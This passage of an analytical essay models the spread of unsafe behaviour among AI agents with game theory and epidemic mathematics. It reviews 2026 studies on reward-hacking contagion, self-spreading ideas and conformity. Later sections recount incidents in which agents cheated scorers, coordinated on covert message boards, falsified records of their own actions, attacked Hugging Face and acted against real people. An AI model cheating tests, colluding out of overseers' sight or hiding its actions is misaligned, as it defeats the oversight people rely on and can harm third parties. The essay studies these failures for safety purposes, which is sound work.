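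The researchers measured the average payoffs between the three types and put them into the replicator equation, which assumes an infinite population. They included no mutation and started each type at a third of the population. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the plain payoff-maximisers replaced both other types.

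Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner plotted the payoffs without listing the numbers, so we cannot repeat the ESS arithmetic, but they also mapped how the shares would change from any other starting mixture, including mixtures in which one type is rare. If a population of cooperators is stable, it returns to full cooperation after a few deceivers appear. A stable population of deceivers likewise eliminates a few cooperators. The prisoner's dilemma result is therefore a priority effect between cooperation and deception.

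*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) also uses the replicator equation, but with 1,000 random starting mixtures. This estimates how often each outcome occurs from a random start, but gives little evidence about how rare types fare, because few random mixtures start with a type at low frequency. With three programs, a given program would start below 1% in about 2% of cases.

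### Tournaments with two copies of each type

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, let models choose every move of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their main tournaments had 24 agents, with two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Gemini model and an OpenAI model. After each of five phases, they multiplied each type's count by the square of its relative fitness (its score per move divided by the average for all types), then rounded to whole agents and adjusted the total to 24. Only one tournament included mutation, in which they kept reintroducing an agent that moved at random.

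The outcome depended on how long matches lasted. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves and grew from two agents to 16. The OpenAI model cooperated in 96% and died out by the third phase. When the chance was 25%, the same models and all the classic strategies stayed at two agents each.

The ESS test explains why short matches favour defection. If each round is the last with probability p, a match lasts 1/p rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players earn an average of 3/p each. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average of 4 + 1/p, which is more than 3/p if p is above 0.5. When p is 0.75, the defector earns 5.3, while two tit-for-tat players earn 4 each. When p is 0.25, the defector earns 8, while they earn 12 each.

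With two copies of each type, all types have equal shares, although each share is only 8% of the population. Rounding makes it hard for a rare type to grow. A type with two agents gains a third only if its score is at least 12% above average, and a type with one agent would need a score 22% above average to gain a second. The unchanging population at 25% therefore does not show that the strategies were equally good. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller changes.

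### From payoffs to misalignment

Defection in these games is not the same as misalignment. A Selfish assistant in the study by Willis and colleagues follows its user's instructions, even if the group suffers. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a customer-service agent should not bend the company's refund policy just because a customer is persistent. Selfish instructions also don't always lead to bad outcomes. In the common pool game with the strongest selection, 87% of users in groups of four ended up with Gemini's Selfish strategies, yet welfare reached 94%.

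Real users may also not copy the strategy with the highest payoff. Willis and colleagues note that their model leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and preferences unrelated to payoff. Without copying, selection does not operate, and the models' own behaviour may move away from what selection would favour. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) calculated that, among four fixed rules, constant defection would take over as the stakes rose. But language models playing the game became more cooperative overall at higher stakes.

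The experimenters also choose the payoffs, and a different choice can reverse the result. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each agent earned 100 units per answer. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for mistakes but 1 unit for each token (a small piece of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement received a rewritten version of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents, so every birth involved a mutation.

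Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for text. Agents initially wrote about 309 tokens per problem, which in the second market meant losing 209 units per round and would use up the starting balance of 1,000 in five rounds. Instructions to answer without showing any working saved money and spread, although they made the answers worse. In a comparison without payments, where the researchers replaced two random agents each round, accuracy rose to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant. Rewriting the instructions therefore does not explain the fall to 10%.

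This is closer to misalignment than defection is, because the agents became worse at the job their instructions described. The agents didn't need to intend this, since Pilgrim and colleagues never told them the payment rule or gave them any feedback. An agent's success depended on how common its strategy was only through competition for places in the population. Each run started with 20 variants of the same instructions, so each founder's line began as 5% of the population. In eight of the ten runs that charged for text, a single founder's line had taken over by the end.

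## Experiments in which behaviour spreads between AI agents

A strategy can also spread by conversion, without anyone copying or selecting AI systems, for example when agents read each other's code or messages. Several research groups tested this in 2026, and most described their results in the language of epidemics.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure contagion by the *reproduction number*, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. For AI agents, R is the average number of other agents each converted agent converts before someone corrects it or its session ends.

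Suppose each converted agent converts k others a week, the removal rate is c, and nothing else changes the numbers. An agent then stays converted for 1/c weeks on average, so

R = k/c

The invasion fitness of the behaviour is k − c. It is positive exactly when R is above 1, because both conditions mean that k is greater than c. If c is 0.10 and k is 0.09, R is 0.9 and invasion fitness is −0.01. If k is 0.15 instead, R is 1.5 and invasion fitness is +0.05. Metz and Geritz give the same two formulas for simple biological populations, with births in place of conversions and deaths in place of removals.

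How fast the behaviour spreads depends on how long agents stay converted, as well as on R. With an R of 1.5, the number of converted agents doubles every 14 weeks if they stay converted for ten weeks on average, but every 14 minutes if they stay converted for ten minutes. Metz, Staňková and Johansson (2015), in *The canonical equation of adaptive dynamics for life histories*, give a general link between R and invasion fitness. When R is close to 1, invasion fitness is approximately ln(R) divided by the average age at which the residents reproduce.

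Like invasion fitness, R depends on the residents. According to *Factors favouring the evolution of multidrug resistance in bacteria*, a strain's R among uninfected hosts may be a poor predictor of whether it can spread where another strain is already established.

### First cases, contagion and recovery

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, divide an outbreak of unsafe behaviour into three processes. An agent first goes wrong by itself, other agents then adopt its behaviour, and some of the affected agents recover or get shut down. In their simplest version,

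R = (contact rate × chance of adoption per contact) / recovery rate

The frequency of first cases does not appear in this formula. Making first cases rarer delays an outbreak but does not make it smaller once it begins. In a large enough population, a first case is almost certain.

Wu and colleagues measured how likely models were to adopt a prohibited behaviour in 20 simulated jobs, such as handling refunds or releasing software. Each model received a legitimate task, a direct request to do something prohibited, or another agent's unfinished work in which the prohibited action was the next step. In the last case, the only new instruction was to continue. The table shows how often four models carried out the prohibited action.

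| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Inherited harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent that almost never starts harmful behaviour may therefore still continue it. The form of the inherited work mattered greatly. DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm when the researchers cut the inherited work off a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, although it often stalled instead of doing the job safely.

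These figures come from one run of each job, so the true rate could be as high as about 14% even where the result was 0%. A model with weakened safeguards wrote the harmful work, and real agents may leave behind less persuasive work. Wu and colleagues also found that two test runs meant to be separate could exchange information over a shared network, so contact is possible. But they did not measure contact or recovery rates, so they could not calculate R, and they did not observe a full outbreak.

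### Measuring R among programming agents

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) estimated R in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They first trained small models that learned to pass programming tests by interfering with the tests instead of solving the problems. An ordinary agent then saw several passing programs from these models while working on a different problem. The next agent saw passing programs by that agent, and so on for six agents. All six used the same model, and only the first saw the cheating models' programs.

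Suppose a small share x of the passing programs are cheats, and each agent sees n of them. It sees a cheat with a probability of about nx, and then produces a cheat of its own with probability a. If agents who see no cheats pass the tests with probability s, cheats make up about nxa/s of the next set of passing programs. So

R = na/s

If n is 5 and a is 10%, R is 1.25 when agents solve 40% of the problems honestly, but 0.63 when they solve 80%. Cheating spreads more easily on hard problems because there are fewer honest successes, so cheats make up a larger share of the total.

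Hu and colleagues estimated R for two Google models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, R was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheats came with comments justifying them. Without such comments, R was below 1. It was also below 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set of problems and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets. In the chains of agents, cheating grew where R was above 1 and declined where it was below.

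The researchers then tested the threshold by mixing correct programs into those that agents passed on. They calculated that R would fall to 1 when the added programs made up about 53% of the candidates. Cheating grew with no added programs, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. This is good evidence that the invasion threshold applies to AI agents, although each condition had only three chains.

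The cheats also changed as they spread. Comments justifying the cheating became more common and more persuasive, and the later versions were more contagious even to other models. Qwen3-235B cheated 12% of the time after seeing five programs from the original source of one cheat, and 67% of the time after seeing five from the sixth agent in a chain that began with that source. An R measured at the start of an outbreak can therefore be too low.

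Having a reviewer screen programs before agents share them multiplies R by the acceptance rate for cheats divided by the acceptance rate for other passing programs. To bring an R of 3.4 below 1, the reviewer must accept cheats less than 29% as often as other passing programs. The reviewer can let some cheats through, but rejecting honest programs lowers the number that can be let through.

Agents can also differ widely in how many others they infect, which an average doesn't show. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that, when an attack spread among AI agents, 43% of those infected in the earlier part of the runs infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 62% of the spread. A single converted agent may therefore convert no one even when R is well above 1.

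### One accepted cheat in a team

Hu and colleagues had to train their first cheating agents, whereas Vaid used released models without further training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. An agent given the faulty test could obey the rule against cheating by submitting a correct program, which would fail the test, or by reporting the fault.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. The main cause was a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who worked in teams without it. A behaviour can therefore be common before it spreads between agents if the instructions seem to reward it.

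Seeing one accepted cheat had a much larger effect, and further cheats added less:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Agents did not need to see several cheats before they copied one, so there is no sign of an Allee effect here. Claude Opus 5.5, however, did not cheat in any of the 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view, and it reported the faulty test every time.

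Vaid suggests that the other models may have copied because the word "accepted" looked like permission and because the teammate's program showed them a method that worked. The evidence supports both reasons. When models saw a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Rejecting a cheat but leaving it visible therefore gives only partial protection.

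### One cheater among 256 agents

To see whether cheating would spread beyond one team, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the programs that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, but was not told whether the system had accepted them. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest programs. The other 191 were live agents that used GPT-5.6 Luna.

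On one problem, 11% of the live agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% cheated after three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

But the planted agent cannot have caused most of the early cheating. In a network with 191 live agents, 11% is 21 agents, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 agents must have started cheating without seeing a cheat. They may have done so because they saw honest teammates fail. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents who saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

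This makes it hard to tell whether R was above 1. Suppose agents decide afresh in each round whether to cheat. If 11% of them start cheating independently every round, an R of about 0.75 is enough to produce the rise from 11% to 30%, and the share would level off at 44%. If independent cases stop after the first round, the same rise requires an R of about 1.4. The rate of cheating among agents without cheating neighbours was only 2%, which favours the higher value, but that figure is an average over all rounds and networks.

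On a second problem, agents followed the rule in all 3,055 cases. Vaid counts an agent once for each round, and four networks of 191 live agents over four rounds would give 3,056. Not even the planted cheater's neighbours copied it on this problem, which shows that R depends on the problem. The result doesn't show that cheating agents became honest when they moved on, because Vaid gave each agent only one problem, so these must be different agents from those that cheated on the first.

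### Invasion or a passing outbreak

Vaid's handover experiment is better evidence of how long conversion lasts. Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so ending a conversation acts like a high removal rate.

A behaviour can spread through one project and still fail to invade the wider population. Suppose cheating reaches 80 agents in each affected project, but each of these projects leads to cheating in only 0.5 later projects on average. The number of affected projects then halves each generation. If shared records spread the cheating to two later projects on average, it would invade.

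Nobody has measured this number. The evidence so far supports calling the cheating in Vaid's networks an outbreak on one problem, but not an invasion of a lasting population. Permanent shared memory could change that, because later agents would still see old cheats. In the shared-memory experiments by Hu and colleagues, agents using Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 29% of their programs when they worked alongside one of the models trained to cheat, but agents using some other models, including GPT-5.5, did not cheat at all.

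### Ideas that encourage their own spread

A cheat spreads because it helps agents pass a test. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread because agents who adopt them try to persuade others. Some were harmless, such as a love of whales, while others promoted the dominance of AI over people or of one country over the rest.

In one set of experiments, six agents worked on a shared software project, and one of them was instructed at the start to spread an idea. The researchers counted another agent as converted if it clearly advocated the idea in its own memory file. Harmless ideas spread among agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and among those using Gemini 3 Flash. The idea of AI supremacy spread among the Gemini agents but not among those using Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could contact only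 one teammate, which then had to persuade the others.

The team also tested longer chains, in which two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost their memory of the conversation. They kept only what they had written to files. If each meeting converts a new agent with probability p, then

R = number of new agents met × p

so an idea can invade if each converted agent meets more than 1/p others. For ideas that asked agents to perform a particular action, converted agents usually wrote the idea into the instructions they read at the start of every session. These agents converted 55% of those they met, so two meetings each would be enough. Agents who stored the idea elsewhere converted only 17% and would need six.

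These rates probably overstate the danger outside the laboratory, because the agents had little else to do. Giving them tasks lowered the rate, mostly because converted agents became distracted and forgot to pass the idea on. Telling agents they were on a social network made them more suspicious, and ideas that travelled by message alone failed to spread on a simulated social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found several attempts to spread ideas on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, but none was very successful.

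Some ideas lost their original content as they spread. A message about American dominance turned into one about the importance of the agents' computer system, and a message about AI rights lost its position on rights. The altered ideas spread about as well as the originals, so counting converted agents alone would have overstated how far the harmful content had spread. The cheats in the experiments by Hu and colleagues instead became more persuasive. The version that spreads best may therefore be more or less harmful than the original.

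### How well warnings work

In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions protected it almost completely. The warning still worked when the researchers searched for ideas that could overcome it. Warned agents also often persuaded the sender to delete the idea, so contact with the residents raised the idea's removal rate.

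Vaid's agents received their warnings from teammates instead. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether a cheat had been accepted, and 82% cheated when it showed that the system had accepted the cheat. Cheating also fell with more warnings. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

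Where the warning appeared also mattered. A chat message reduced cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. In a separate experiment with an accepted cheat, a note above an honest teammate's code hardly helped, as 78 of 84 agents cheated with it and 81 without it.

Warnings need not reach everyone. If a share v of agents can no longer be converted and agents meet at random, R falls to R(1 − v). The behaviour cannot invade if

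v > 1 − 1/R

Stopping the spread requires protecting a third of the agents if R is 1.5, and 71% if R is 3.4. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for vaccination. It assumes that the protection lasts and that unprotected agents do not interact mostly with each other.

### Conformity and tipping points

One example was often enough to convert an agent to cheating, but opinions can spread differently, because agents may follow whichever view most others hold. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In groups of 50 copies of a model, one agent at a time saw a list of the others' opinions and chose which of the two to support.

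Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. In almost all cases, this formula fitted the probability that an agent chooses A:

P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity, and h measures the model's own preference for A. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time, so the group moves towards A. But if everyone else supports B, an agent chooses A only 2.7% of the time. From that start, support for A settles at about 3.5%, and A takes over only if its share rises above about 40%.

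The result is a priority effect with a high invasion barrier. A group can remain with the opinion its members would not have chosen from an even start. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, although some of their opinion pairs were as harmless as cats against dogs. By their formula, a group can get stuck in this way if β is above 1 and the size of h is less than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

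where artanh is the inverse of tanh. With β = 2 the limit is about 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. The Gemini and ChatGPT models were small ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini, so these shares may not hold for the strongest current models.

To find the tipping point, the researchers added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. On one question about gender, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 to the opinion it would not have chosen from an even split, and the group kept that opinion after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 could not produce a lasting change. In some cases, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough.

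The share of stubborn agents needed to tip a group therefore varies. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the formula of De Marzo and colleagues implies that it would take six stubborn agents to move a group of 50 from B to A, but 15 to move it from A to B. Ordinary newcomers would be less effective, because they would themselves conform to the majority.

Conformity usually protects the residents from a rare strategy, whether the residents are aligned or not. It works against them when newcomers arrive in large numbers or seem more numerous than they are. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a small group that posts more than the others could pass the tipping point without gaining members.

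### Planted cases, short runs and different models

All five teams supplied the first case themselves in their main tests of spread, and none followed it for long.

| Study | First case | What the agents did | How far the researchers followed the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Work by a model with weakened safeguards | Simulated office and technical jobs | One handover |
| Hu and colleagues (chains) | A model trained to cheat | Programming problems | Six agents in a row |
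| Vaid (networks) | One planted cheater | One programming problem | Four rounds |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues (chains) | One agent with the idea in its instructions | Conversations in pairs | Up to ten agents in a row |
| De Marzo and colleagues | A chosen starting majority or stubborn agents | Choices between two opinions | Within a group of 50 |

Planting a case is a sound way to measure conversion, but it cannot show how often cases arise in normal use. The short runs are a more serious problem for judging invasion, because after four rounds an R of 0.9 and an R of 1.1 can look much the same, especially if new cases keep appearing.

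The models also rank differently between experiments. After seeing ten programs from one of the models that Hu and colleagues had trained to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85% of the time, Claude Opus 5 17% and GPT-5.5 less than 1%. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model copied accepted cheats, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The experiments used different model versions, cheats and instructions. Vaid explicitly forbade cheating, whereas Hu and colleagues only asked agents with a shared memory to write correct solutions that passed the tests.

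Testing a model on a single attempt can also understate how readily it cheats. GPT-5.5 almost never copied a cheat at first, but when Hu and colleagues let it revise programs that had failed, it cheated in up to about 30% of cases.

These differences matter because nearly all the chains and networks consisted of copies of one model. In a mixed population, some of the agents that a converted agent meets will resist. If half of the agents use a model that never converts and agents meet at random, R falls by half, so a cheat with an R of 1.5 among copies of the susceptible model would have an R of 0.75 and die out. The resistant agents would give much less protection if each company ran a single model and its agents worked mostly with one another.

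## Incidents involving groups of AI agents in 2026

The contagion experiments began with planted cases, but in the summer of 2026 groups of agents formed without a planted case during tests at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Each record shows in detail how a behaviour spread on one occasion, but there is no comparison group.

### A message board among isolated agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It gave each agent a separate task and intended the agents to work alone. Some agents discovered they could leave messages for each other on a shared server that supplied them with software. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by combining login details they found online with previously unknown security flaws.

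Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the program scoring their tasks. They had already worked out the answers but believed the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers, without the attack that spread among them.

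OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, though some only briefly.

The board's early growth was fast but not exponential. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, so the number had doubled about every 31 minutes. At that rate, about 2,800 would have posted after six hours, but only 76 had. If at least 10,000 agents were running by then, fewer than 1% had posted. Growth may have slowed because few of the remaining agents were exploring the server. Many more joined when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July.

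The attack then spread among agents that were already on the board. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract files from Hugging Face, and another repeated the method and posted it. The share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% that day.

### What happened after OpenAI cleared the board

Agents had used a board like this before. OpenAI's report traces the practice to 12 May, when an agent in training needed a missing file and left a note asking others for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. In early July, the agents' heavy use of the server crashed it, and OpenAI replaced it, which erased all the messages. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training, believing it had fixed the problem.

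The agents in the next round of tests set up a new board by a different method in less than a day. A few hours later, an agent that did not know about this board started the one that became the main board.

| Date | What disappeared | What remained | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | All messages | Models trained while the first board existed | Two new boards on 8 July |
| 12 July | Most agents on the board, for unknown reasons | The messages | Less activity, then new agents found the board |
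| 20 July | Access to the parts of the server used for messages, and the tests themselves | The models | OpenAI shut down the main model and its relatives |

Erasing the messages on 5–6 July reset the behaviour's share to zero but did not change u, the rate of new cases in the invasion condition for AI. That rate must have been high for two agents to start boards independently on the same day. OpenAI found that training had occasionally rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious exchanges, such as passing on data, rose sharply. The models could therefore carry the tendency in their weights, and clearing a server could not remove it from there.

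When the agents' sessions ended on 12 July, their messages remained on the board. Later agents rediscovered the board and adopted a system for signing messages that the earlier agents had invented. On 19 July, agents using a different model regained control of the server using material that earlier agents had left there. Ending the sessions was therefore not enough to remove the behaviour while the shared record survived. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, most of the effect of seeing a cheat vanished when a new agent took over with only written notes.

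### Agents that helped their successors

A smaller incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a computer security challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code.

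Nine of the 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21% of its 43 runs) and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of its 35 runs). The 44 runs with other models had no such actions.

These runs were not all independent. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the unauthorised actions to a single line of activity that one agent began. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour by itself.

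### Sorting or conversion

The OpenAI incident looks like an invasion by conversion, but the board may instead have gathered agents that were already inclined to cheat. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

The tasks that agents discussed support this. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join, since they had more time to explore. On 8 May, before anyone had left a note, an agent with an impossible task had tried on its own to break through the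 server to the internet.

If sorting is strong, we can infer little about a typical agent from the 90% who joined the attack. Suppose that 5% of agents are willing to break rules and only they find the board. All of them might then join an attack even if the board made no agent more willing to break rules. Sorting could also explain why no agent alerted a human, since agents more likely to object may never have seen the board. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and one that refused to take part in the attack.

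But sorting cannot explain why hundreds of agents already on the board switched to the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July. They had been working on other ways to cheat, and switched after reading that the attack worked. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following an assignment from another agent or dividing up work, and 21 as trying to help their peers. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, and the model they used for most of their analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack.

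Most likely, impossible tasks and large budgets determined which agents reached the board, and contact with other agents then determined what they did there. The attack on Hugging Face spread by conversion, but most of the agents that joined were probably already willing to break rules.

Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would give the others information, sometimes after another agent pressed them to. A desire to pass their own task would not explain this. Many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their own chances, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. To measure how much the board changed agents' behavior, researchers would have to give the same impossible tasks to agents with and without a board.

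### Copies that change together

Invasion analysis assumes that a new type starts rare among residents that behave differently. Copies of one model may all change at once, which would violate this assumption. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their version of a shared program. It also describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

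A behaviour that appears in this way may never have to grow from small numbers. If 10,000 copies receive tasks at random and 22% of the tasks are impossible, about 2,200 copies face an impossible task from the start. If they all cheat, cheats make up 22% of the population, which is above many of the thresholds that stop a rare type. A reproduction number would not predict this, because no agent has converted another.

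About 95% of the agents in the attack used a single research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Some of them probably reacted in the same way to the same situation, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly, at least 4,400 had a task that no model had solved. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board came from this group, 73% or more of the group never used the board. The proportion that never used it could be lower for the research model, because OpenAI launched agents on other models too.

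The agents' recorded reasoning sometimes shows whether they copied an idea or had it independently. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. Some hours after that, a third agent looked at an existing mailbox and decided to copy the practice.

Methods agents used to falsify records of their own actions had a similar history. At least three agents seem to have found one independently, but others did not take up their methods. When another agent posted ready-made instructions on 9 July, many others tried them, and at least 30 agents had falsified records by the end of the day. The total eventually reached at least 96 of about 1,300 agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined. The order of events is uncertain because the researchers had to reconstruct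 many of the times. Still, it appears that copies of a model often had the same idea independently, and that an idea became common when an agent made it easy to copy.

### Whether ambitious goals lead agents to recruit

Anderson argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, for three reasons:

- **Formation:** An ambitious goal needs more computing power, skill and access than one agent has, so agents with such goals have more reason to recruit others.
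- **Drift:** If agents in a group sometimes acquire new goals, the more ambitious goals give them more reason to seek influence and are therefore more likely to spread.
- **Selection:** If developers or accidents break up groups, those with the most persistent goals are the most likely to survive or form again.

The first argument resembles the theory of clusters, in which a type that fails alone can succeed with partners. Anderson considers the OpenAI incident consistent with the argument, because agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck. But they got stuck on impossible tasks, and their goal was only to pass a test. They recruited others because the goal was beyond their abilities, which can also be true of a modest goal. Anderson expects that more capable agents will get stuck mainly on ambitious goals, but that would follow only if developers stopped giving them modest tasks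 that are impossible.

The evidence on drift is mixed. Anderson acknowledges that the group kept its modest goal and says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily. However, the group's methods escalated from requests for help to an attack on another company, which shows that a group can become more dangerous while its final goal stays the same. The AI model classified the motives of 100 agents, and 66 had a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or login details.

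Anderson cites the board's return after OpenAI had cleared it as evidence of selection. The return shows persistence, but clearing the server erased every message, whatever its writer wanted, so it could not have favoured ambitious groups over modest ones. Anderson also suggests that accounts of such incidents could enter training data and make later models more likely to form groups, though he does not expect a large effect.

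### Unknown failures and missing safeguards

Neither incident shows how often groups of agents fail to form. Most of the records OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues came from a search for agents that had interacted with the main board, so the investigators could not study agents that never looked for a channel, or that left messages elsewhere and got no answer. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Many of these boards may have stayed small, just as many introduced species die out before anyone records them. Without knowing how many failed to grow, we cannot estimate the chance that one message leads to a large group.

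Both organisations had also switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. AISI gave its agents open internet access and disabled filters against dangerous hacking. Its instructions led some agents to wrongly believe that they could not solve the challenge within the rules. However, AISI notes that agents broke the rules even in some runs where they had the information needed to solve it properly.

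In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its products could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the cases OpenAI tried. These results suggest that such an attack would be much rarer in ordinary use.

But a 100-fold reduction in the rate leaves the same number of cases if 100 times as many agents are running. The figure also concerns attacks on infrastructure, so it does not measure how agents with normal safeguards would respond to a message board where hundreds of others had already joined an attack.
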